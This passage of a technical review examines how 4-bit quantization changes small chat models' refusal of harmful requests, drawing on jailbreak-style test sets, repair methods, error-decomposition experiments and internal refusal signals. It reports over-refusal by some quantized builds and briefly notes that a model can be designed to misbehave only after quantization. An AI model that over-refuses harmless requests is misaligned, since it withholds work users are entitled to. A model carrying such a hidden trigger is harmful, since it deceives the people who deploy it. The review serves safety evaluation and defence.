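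The range of 24% to 27% is narrow, so most of these stereotypes appear regardless of the level of compression. Whether the rate rises with more compression depends on which AI judge scores the answers. Letting the model reason before it answers roughly halved the effect in some model families and made no difference in others. Ferrara also points out that quantizers use data about general capability to select which weights get extra precision, and that this data contains no signal about avoiding bias.

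Over-refusal means declining harmless requests. Unless it is measured, a rise in refusals of harmful requests could mean either that a build recognizes them better or that it refuses more requests of every kind. Kaya tested three small models on 250 plainly safe requests and 210 harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. The table shows the percentage that each 16-bit original refused and the change at 4 bits, in percentage points.

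| Model | Plain requests: original | Change at 4 bits | Jailbreak-style requests: original | Change at 4 bits |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.0 | −6.4 | 8.6 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.2 | −0.4 | 9.5 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.6 | +1.2 | 21.0 | −8.6 |

The 4-bit Llama build also complied with fewer harmful jailbreaks than its original, and it refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it seems to react more strongly to the style itself. Refusals of these harmless requests rose by 5.7 percentage points (12 of 210 requests), with a p-value of 0.017 before correcting for multiple comparisons. This is suggestive evidence from one build. The two Qwen builds mostly became more willing to answer harmless requests, so the direction of the change depends on the model here too.

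### Measuring divergence on safety prompts

Neither Kadadekar nor Kaya measured KL directly on harmful requests. Kadadekar used quality scores and first-token entropy, and Kaya's likelihood measurements cover only replies to harmless prompts. Their results therefore don't show how well KL on safety prompts predicts a change in refusal.

Such a measurement would need little computation. Both models would process each prompt in the correct chat template, followed by the first few tokens of the original's reply, and the average would cover only those reply tokens. Five tokens for each of 500 prompts would give 2,500 positions, less than 2% of the number that llama.cpp scores on WikiText-2. The first token alone would often not be enough, because a reply that begins with "I" can continue with "can't help" or "can show you how".

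The test should also record how much probability each model gives to refusals, to show whether quantization made them more or less likely. Adding harmless requests in the same style would reveal over-refusal. Running the test on builds with known refusal rates, such as the 45 quantized builds in Kadadekar's audit, could show whether its results predict refusal rates. An attacker can also exploit quantization by designing a model that behaves well at full precision but misbehaves once someone quantizes it.

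### Repairing or protecting refusal

Researchers have proposed several ways to preserve safety training during quantization or repair it afterwards. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) evaluated common quantization methods with different calibration datasets and proposed a "safety patch" for the quantized model. They measured safety by how often harmful instructions succeeded, and general ability by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's replies to those of an older model. In *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, Le proposes projecting the quantized weights back into "safety-aligned subspaces", which are sets of directions in weight space associated with safe behaviour.

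Other methods act during quantization. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) combines quantization with a new round of safety alignment. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) changes what the quantizer optimizes. Ordinary methods try to reproduce the original model's outputs and treat all errors alike. A contrastive loss also draws the model towards one kind of output and away from another, so errors that weaken alignment can count for more. *Critical Weight Protection*, the source of the Korean results, tries to identify the weights that matter most for safety and fairness and shield them from quantization error. Kadadekar's measurements of safety-related neurons give this approach only weak support.

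Calibrating on safety data is the simplest idea, because it needs no new quantization method. If the sample text for an importance matrix includes refusals, the quantizer can give more protection to the weights they rely on. How much more depends on the proportion of safety data in the sample. Suppose a weight has an average squared input of 1 on ordinary text and 50 on harmful requests and their refusals. If 1% of the sample is safety data, the average is 1.49, and the weight gets little extra protection. If half of the sample is safety data, the average is 25.5, but the quantizer then gives less protection to weights that matter only for ordinary text.

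The refusal rate alone is not enough to judge a repair. Suppose the original refuses 95% of harmful requests, the quantized build 75% and the repaired build 90%. The repair has recovered 15 of the 20 lost points, but a build that refused every request, harmful or not, would score 100%. A fair test would therefore also include general tasks and harmless requests written in a similar style to the harmful ones, all using prompts that were not used in the repair. It would also help to measure KL from the original on the same prompts, which should fall if the repair restores the original's behaviour but could rise if it adds refusals where the original gave none.

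## Whether the size or the pattern of rounding error changes refusal

Audits of quantized models disagree about whether refusals become rarer. One possible reason is that refusal is fragile, so any large enough change to a given model's weights would shift its refusals in the same direction. The audits would then disagree because they tested different models. Another possibility is that the pattern of rounding error matters, meaning which weights go up, which go down, and by how much. Two builds of one model could then behave differently at the same number of bits.

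In November 2026, Kaya tried to separate the effects of error size and pattern on refusal by giving models artificial errors exactly as large as those of 4-bit rounding. Kaya reported that real and artificial errors had the same effect in some model families and different effects in others. *What Makes Quantization for Large Language Models Hard?* (2024) had already made a similar comparison for general performance.

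The new study covers three chat models: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. Its main 4-bit format is the default in MLX, the framework for Apple computers. This format rounds each weight to the nearest available value and stores a scale and an offset for every 64 weights, which brings the total to 4.5 bits per weight. In the "forced start" setting, the model continues a reply that has already begun to comply with a harmful request (562 requests). In the "free start" setting, the model writes the whole reply to an adversarial request, which is written to get past refusals (400 requests). An AI judge, Qwen2.5-14B, decided whether each reply fulfilled the request. Kaya fixed the main tests in advance, but recorded them in dated entries in a private repository rather than in a public registry.

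### What an 8-bit copy already changes

An 8-bit build is close enough to its original to serve as a control. The table compares 8-bit builds with their 16-bit originals in the forced start. Its first row shows how much less log-probability the 8-bit build gives to the original's replies to harmless prompts than the original does.

| | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
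| Likelihood lost, nats per token | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Replies that match word for word | 8% | 35% | 7% |
| Labels that changed | 9.6% | 10.1% | 3.0% |
| Change in compliance, points | +0.7 | −1.2 | −1.2 |

None of the changes in compliance is statistically significant. For Qwen2.5-3B, about 54 labels changed, roughly 29 towards compliance and 25 away from it. Greedy decoding caused these changes, because when two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny shift in their probabilities can produce a different reply. The software was not the cause, since running the original Qwen2.5-3B and Llama weights a second time reproduced all 100 test replies exactly. A single request that the original model refuses and the quantized build fulfils is therefore very weak evidence that quantization damaged the model.

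At 4 bits, the share of changed labels roughly doubles, to 18.0%, 18.5% and 8.0%. For Llama, random sampling alone changes at least as many labels. With sampling on, two runs of the original disagreed on 18.9% of prompts, and a run of the original disagreed with a run of the 4-bit build on 19.4%. Two sampled runs of the original Qwen2.5-3B disagreed on 15.1%, somewhat less than the share that changed at 4 bits.

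Eight-bit rounding does change some decisions, though. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) measured how many of two models' decisions change when only the software changes. For one model, an 8-bit GGUF build changed 21 of about 2,400 decisions (a total inferred from the percentages), while repeated runs in llama.cpp changed none. Switching to another program changed fewer decisions than 8-bit quantization did, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Q4_K_M changed at least 4 percentage points more decisions than any change of software did. Kaya's control therefore probably includes a small quantization effect, which makes it a slightly stricter baseline than a true zero.

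### Two shifts in opposite directions

The 4-bit builds changed compliance by these amounts, in percentage points:

| | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Forced start | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Free start | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only two of the six changes are significant under McNemar's test after correction for multiple comparisons. In the forced start, Qwen2.5-3B's share of harmful replies rose from 18.0% to 24.2%, with 68 replies becoming harmful and 33 ceasing to be. In the free start, the share of requests Llama fulfilled fell from 45.0% to 34.8%, with 54 changes towards refusal and 13 towards compliance. With Llama's 8-bit build, the share fell by only 1.3 percentage points on the same requests.

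Qwen2.5-3B's shift was 19.4 points by human labels (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4), compared with 6.2 by the judge's labels. The figures differ partly because replies stopped at 128 tokens, which cut off 85% of those from the 4-bit build. The judge tended to count only replies that contained harmful content, while the human annotator also counted replies that had clearly begun to deliver it.

The larger figure also rests on few labels, which are good evidence for the direction of the shift but poor evidence for its size. Kaya, the only annotator, saw the two replies in each pair side by side in random order, without knowing which build wrote which. Kaya labelled all 101 pairs on which the judge had given the two builds different verdicts. Only the 4-bit build's reply was harmful in 34 of these pairs, and only the original's in 9, a difference that contributes 4.4 points. The other 15 points come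 from a sample of 50 pairs on which the judge had given both builds the same verdict. Of those 50 pairs, 25 represent 393 requests, so each of the 25 can move the estimate by 2.8 points.

Qwen3-4B's result is less clearly null than it looks in the table. In a preliminary set of 200 adversarial requests, its 4-bit build complied 10.0 points more often than the original. The effect shrank to 3.8 points on the 400 new requests, which Kaya had held back. (Llama's drop shrank less, from 14.5 points to 10.3.) But the 4-bit build also complied 3.8 points more often on SORRY-Bench, a separate collection of harmful requests (interval 1.8 to 6.0), and refused fewer harmless requests written in an adversarial style. A small shift towards compliance seems more likely than none.

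The 4-bit build of Llama also refused more of the harmless requests in the same style, so its drop in compliance with harmful requests does not mean that it became better at recognising harm. Its odds of not complying rose by a factor of 1.5 on the harmful requests and 1.7 on the harmless ones. This comparison is rough, because only 22 of the 210 harmless requests changed label and the judge used a different rubric for the harmless set.

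The effect also depends on whether the model writes its own opening. Llama's drop almost disappeared (−1.3 points) when Kaya gave it the adversarial requests with the reply already begun. Qwen2.5-3B did not become more compliant in this setup either (−3.3 points, not significant), so its shift in the forced-start test may depend on the particular requests or on how compliant the opening is.

### Taking the rounding error apart

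Let $W$ be a matrix of original weights and $\hat W$ the same matrix after 4-bit rounding. The rounding error is

$$E = \hat W - W$$

Kaya stored altered copies of the weights at 16 bits, so the copies differed only in the error added to $W$. The table shows how much each copy's compliance changed in the two combinations of model and setting with a clear shift.

| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
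| :--- | ---: | ---: |
| Real error, $E$ | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Reversed, $-E$ | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, three versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half, $\frac{1}{2}E$ | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double, $2E$ | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The 16-bit copies with the real rounding error are a check on the construction. They should reproduce the 4-bit builds' shifts of +6.2 and −10.3 points, and they nearly do. On the first 150 requests, though, Qwen2.5-3B's copy shifted by 0.7 points and the real build by 4.7, and the two agreed closely only after a rerun on all 562. Their weights are practically the same, so the early gap shows how noisy a 150-request test is.

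Reversing the error keeps its size and its distribution over the weights but turns every increase into a decrease. If any disturbance of this size pushed the model in one direction, the reversed error would push it the same way as the real one. Instead, the estimates changed sign. Neither reversed result is significant by itself, but both differ clearly from the real build's. Half the difference between the real and reversed shifts gives the part that depends on the sign of the error:

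$$\frac{6.2 - (-3.0)}{2} = 4.6 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{-10.3 - 3.7}{2} = -7.0$$

Half the sum of the two shifts, which is the part that stays the same under both signs of the rounding error, is +1.6 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −3.3 for Llama. Up to a third of Llama's shift may be a general tendency to refuse more when something disturbs its weights.

Shuffling the errors within each group of 64 weights tests whether it matters which weight gets which error. Gaussian noise that matches only the overall size of the error in each matrix row tests the effect of size alone. The six random versions change refusal by an average of +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama, with intervals that include zero. The real builds differ from these averages by 5.8 and 9.1 points, respectively. Kaya concludes that both shifts are specific to the rounding error.

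That conclusion holds for the direction of the shifts on average, but individual random errors also changed behaviour. One Gaussian version made Llama comply 6.5 points more often and one shuffled version 7.3 points less often, both with intervals that exclude zero. Kaya's intervals account for the choice of requests but not for the choice of random errors. To account for the latter, assume that the effects of random errors follow a normal distribution, with its mean and spread estimated from the six. Allowing for uncertainty in those estimates, a new random error would have an effect at least as far from the mean as that of the real one about 15% of the time for Llama and 5% for Qwen2.5-3B. Six draws are too few to check the assumption, but these percentages leave open that rounding error is just another arbitrary disturbance whose effect happened to be far to one side. Its pattern would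 then still determine the direction of the shift, but would not be special to quantization.

The shuffled versions complicate the result for Llama, because all three reduced compliance, by 4.8 points on average, while none of the Gaussian ones did. Shuffling preserves the sum of the errors in each group, but Gaussian noise does not. If the inputs to a group tend to have similar values, that sum affects the output regardless of where the individual errors are. This could explain some of the difference, though three draws of each kind may also differ by chance.

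For task performance, the size of the rounding error seems to matter more than its pattern. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) studied activations rounded after a rotation that makes the errors more like noise. Noise of the same size reproduced 59% of the damage to Llama-3.2-3B's score on a retrieval test and 63% of the damage to Gemma-2-2B's, and most of the remaining damage followed the size of the error. Refusal probably differs because random errors can push a refusal rate up or down, so their effects can cancel. Large errors in almost any direction make a capable model worse at retrieval, so their effects add up.

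### Half the error

When the real error is doubled or halved without changing its pattern, the shifts in refusal vary nearly linearly with its size, with slopes of +4.6 and −7.2 points per unit of $E$. KL divergence grows with the square of the error when errors are small, so halving the error removes about three-quarters of the divergence but only about half of the change in refusal. If the shift stayed linear, reducing KL a hundredfold would still leave a tenth of it.

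Llama's half-size build lost only 0.005 nats per token of likelihood, which is equivalent to a 0.5% rise in perplexity on the same replies. A perplexity check would probably miss a change that small, yet compliance had already fallen by 5.8 points (interval 2.2 to 9.2).

The likelihood loss is related to KL but does not estimate it, because Kaya measured it on greedy replies to 200 harmless prompts, whereas Amini and colleagues' estimates need text sampled from the original. If $\delta_i$ is the change in the logit of token $i$, the likelihood lost at a position where the original ranks token 1 first is

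$$\log\frac{p_1}{q_1} = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) + \mathbb{E}_p[\delta] - \delta_1$$

When a build raises the logit of the top token by more than the average, the last two terms are negative and the likelihood loss understates the divergence. This appears to have happened with Llama, where the likelihood loss was 0.038 nats per token with the real error and 0.061 with the reversed error. Reversing the error roughly reverses the sign of the last two terms but leaves KL about the same, so averaging the two losses mostly cancels those terms and gives 0.050 nats. If the logits change in proportion to the weight errors, this average is an estimate of the real build's KL on these replies. The half-size build's KL would be a quarter of that, about 0.012 nats, which is more than twice its likelihood loss.

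The figure of 0.012 nats is only an estimate, since Kaya did not measure KL, but it is small. The Q4_K_M build of Llama 2 7B has about the same divergence on Wikipedia text in llama.cpp's measurements, and few people would reject a build because of it. The result shows that a small divergence can accompany a substantial change in refusal, but not how often such a shift occurs in published builds, because no ordinary quantizer produces the half-size error.

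### Other 4-bit builds

Different quantizers make different errors at the same file size, so comparing them is a more realistic test. The table shows the likelihood lost, in nats per token, and the change in compliance, in points, again for Qwen2.5-3B with the forced start and Llama with the free start.

| Build | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B: likelihood lost | Qwen2.5-3B: change | Llama: likelihood lost | Llama: change |
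| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| MLX, groups of 32 | 5.00 | 0.108 | +4.1 | 0.026 | – |
| MLX, mixed 4 and 6 bits | 4.77 | 0.114 | +8.0 | 0.028 | – |
| MLX, groups of 64 | 4.50 | 0.144 | +6.2 | 0.038 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | 0.080 | +4.8 | 0.032 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | – | – | 0.043 | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | 0.265 | −0.7 | 0.069 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | – | −1.2 | – | +2.5 |

Neither bits per weight nor likelihood puts the shifts in order. For Qwen2.5-3B, MXFP4 lost the most likelihood and had no significant shift, while the mixed recipe spent extra bits on sensitive tensors and had the largest. AWQ writes the same file format as the default MLX build and still left Llama's compliance almost unchanged. (The GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B did not work at all, so Kaya excluded it.)

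Q4_K_M did not shift either model significantly, but it changed 15.8% of the labels for Qwen2.5-3B and 11.5% for Llama. The changes were split almost evenly between more and less compliance (about 41 one way and 48 the other for Qwen2.5-3B). The intervals still allow a shift of several points, up to +6.0 for Llama. Kadadekar's audit found a similar result, with no Q4_K_M build changing judged refusal by more than 2.73 points. These results don't show that Q4_K_M is safe in general, because neither study provides a way to predict which builds will shift. Kaya also made these files without an importance matrix, and using one would change the rounding errors.

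In Llama, how closely a build's rounding error resembles that of a tested build does not reliably predict its shift in refusal. GPTQ's error has a cosine similarity of 0.32 to the default MLX error, and its shift is half as large. MXFP4's error has a similarity of only 0.07, but its shift is larger and in the same direction. These results and those from the shuffled versions suggest that several kinds of rounding make Llama refuse more, though AWQ and Q4_K_M are exceptions. The evidence that the error's pattern alone sets the direction of the shift is clearer for Qwen2.5-3B.

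On ordinary text, by contrast, Chang and colleagues found that different quantizers do badly on the same inputs. The two results are compatible, because the answer to an input can shift under every quantization method but in a different direction in each quantized model.

All of these results come from three models with 3 to 4 billion weights, and refusal may change less in larger models. Greedy decoding with one reply per request also differs from how most programs run models, which is by sampling. Kaya's sampling runs cover only the forced start, so they do not show whether Llama's drop in the free start would also occur with sampling.

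### Readings from inside the model

A signal inside the model that predicted refusal would be cheaper than generating and judging thousands of replies. The best-known candidate is the refusal direction. To find it, researchers average a model's activations over harmful requests and subtract the average over harmless ones:

$$\mathbf r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t\in D_{\text{harmful}}}\mathbf x(t) - \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t\in D_{\text{harmless}}}\mathbf x(t)$$

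Here $\mathbf x(t)$ is the activation at a chosen layer and token position. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) looked for the most effective layer and position in compressed versions of two Llama chat models. The layer and position stayed the same in all four quantized versions (8-bit and AWQ), but one or both changed in four of the five pruned versions, which had some of their weights deleted.

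The refusal direction can remain intact while the model's state moves along it, so Kaya measured the projection, which is how far the state at the start of a reply lies in that direction. In Qwen2.5-3B with the forced start, the real error lowered the projection by 0.80 and the reversed error raised it by 0.13, as expected from the behaviour. But one Gaussian version lowered it by 0.66 and MXFP4 lowered it by 0.61, without a significant rise in compliance. In the free start, where this build's behaviour did not shift significantly, the projection fell even further, by 1.42.

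Llama's projection also moved in the expected direction, but only by 0.13. Doubling the error caused the largest drop in compliance but moved the projection the wrong way. Across all the builds tested, the correlation between the change in projection and the change in compliance was −0.44 for Qwen2.5-3B ($p = 0.10$) and −0.54 for Llama ($p = 0.047$). These correlations are too weak to decide whether a particular build is safe to use.

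One reason may be that refusal does not depend on a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal and found them geometrically distinct, so a projection on one average direction could miss changes along some of them. First-token entropy also did not consistently rise or fall with refusal. According to Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 146*, AWQ raised it and GPTQ lowered it, but both produced builds that refused much less.

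In *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou propose a cause that depends on the pattern of rounding error. They quantized stored context instead of weights, and they attribute the collapse of refusal to overlap between the channels that carry it and unusually large activations. Large values force coarser rounding on other values that share their scale, so refusal could weaken while most other behaviour does not. Measuring the same overlap for weight quantization might show why Kaya's builds differ.

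Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, try to measure whether a model recognises danger before it writes anything. Their method, JADR, applies an existing tool called the Jacobian lens. The lens estimates how a small change in a layer's state would affect the final state, and from this works out which words the layer is making available for the reply. The procedure has three steps:

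1. It reads the 100 highest-ranked words at every layer, at the last token before the reply.
2. It counts how many belong to a fixed list of 170 safety words, such as "illegal" and "dangerous".
3. It compares the counts for 313 harmful requests with those for 320 harmless requests that merely sound alarming.

The result, SafetyAUC, is the probability that a random harmful request has a higher count than a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 means no recognition, and 1 means perfect separation. A parallel score uses 47 words associated with compliance, such as "sure" and "step". It rises when these words become relatively more common on harmful requests.

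At 8 bits, SafetyAUC changed by no more than 0.011 in any of the six models. The effects at 4 bits were uneven. The table lists them alongside the models' actual replies to the harmful requests, with the 16-bit figure first.

| Model | SafetyAUC change | Compliance score change | Harmful replies | Refusals |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.000 | +0.013 | 2.2% → 2.2% | 95.8% → 96.2% |
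| Qwen3-1.7B | −0.041 | +0.047 | 20.4% → 18.8% | 38.3% → 40.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.004 | +0.048 | 4.8% → 4.8% | 70.6% → 72.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.006 | +0.038 | 6.7% → 5.4% | 75.4% → 78.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, extra safety training | +0.003 | +0.003 | 34.5% → 32.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-4B, refusal removed | +0.086 | +0.012 | 90.4% → 87.5% | 0% → 0% |

In Prosvirnin and colleagues' behavioural tests, no 4-bit build gave more harmful replies than its original, and the three Qwen3 models with the worst internal readings refused slightly more often. These results do not support their claim that increased compliance with dangerous prompts is the main vulnerability of quantized models. The compliance score is also ambiguous, because words like "provide" and "guide" appear in polite refusals too.

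The model whose refusal someone had removed still refused nothing after 4-bit rounding, although they report that rounding partly restored it. Its SafetyAUC rose from 0.59 to 0.68 only because the average number of safety words fell further on harmless requests than on harmful ones, where it fell from 18.5 to 15.2. The version with extra safety training also shows a refusal rate of zero, but this is because it warns that a request is illegal and then offers an alternative, which the pattern-based refusal count does not recognise.

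Prosvirnin and colleagues suggest that internal readings can reveal damage before harmful replies become more common. This is still possible, because their harmful requests were plain and a weakened model may fail only under pressure. Kaya's Qwen2.5-3B build, for example, shifted clearly only when its reply had already begun by complying. But the method depends on a word list and correlations, and nobody has yet used it to predict whether builds like Kaya's will refuse.
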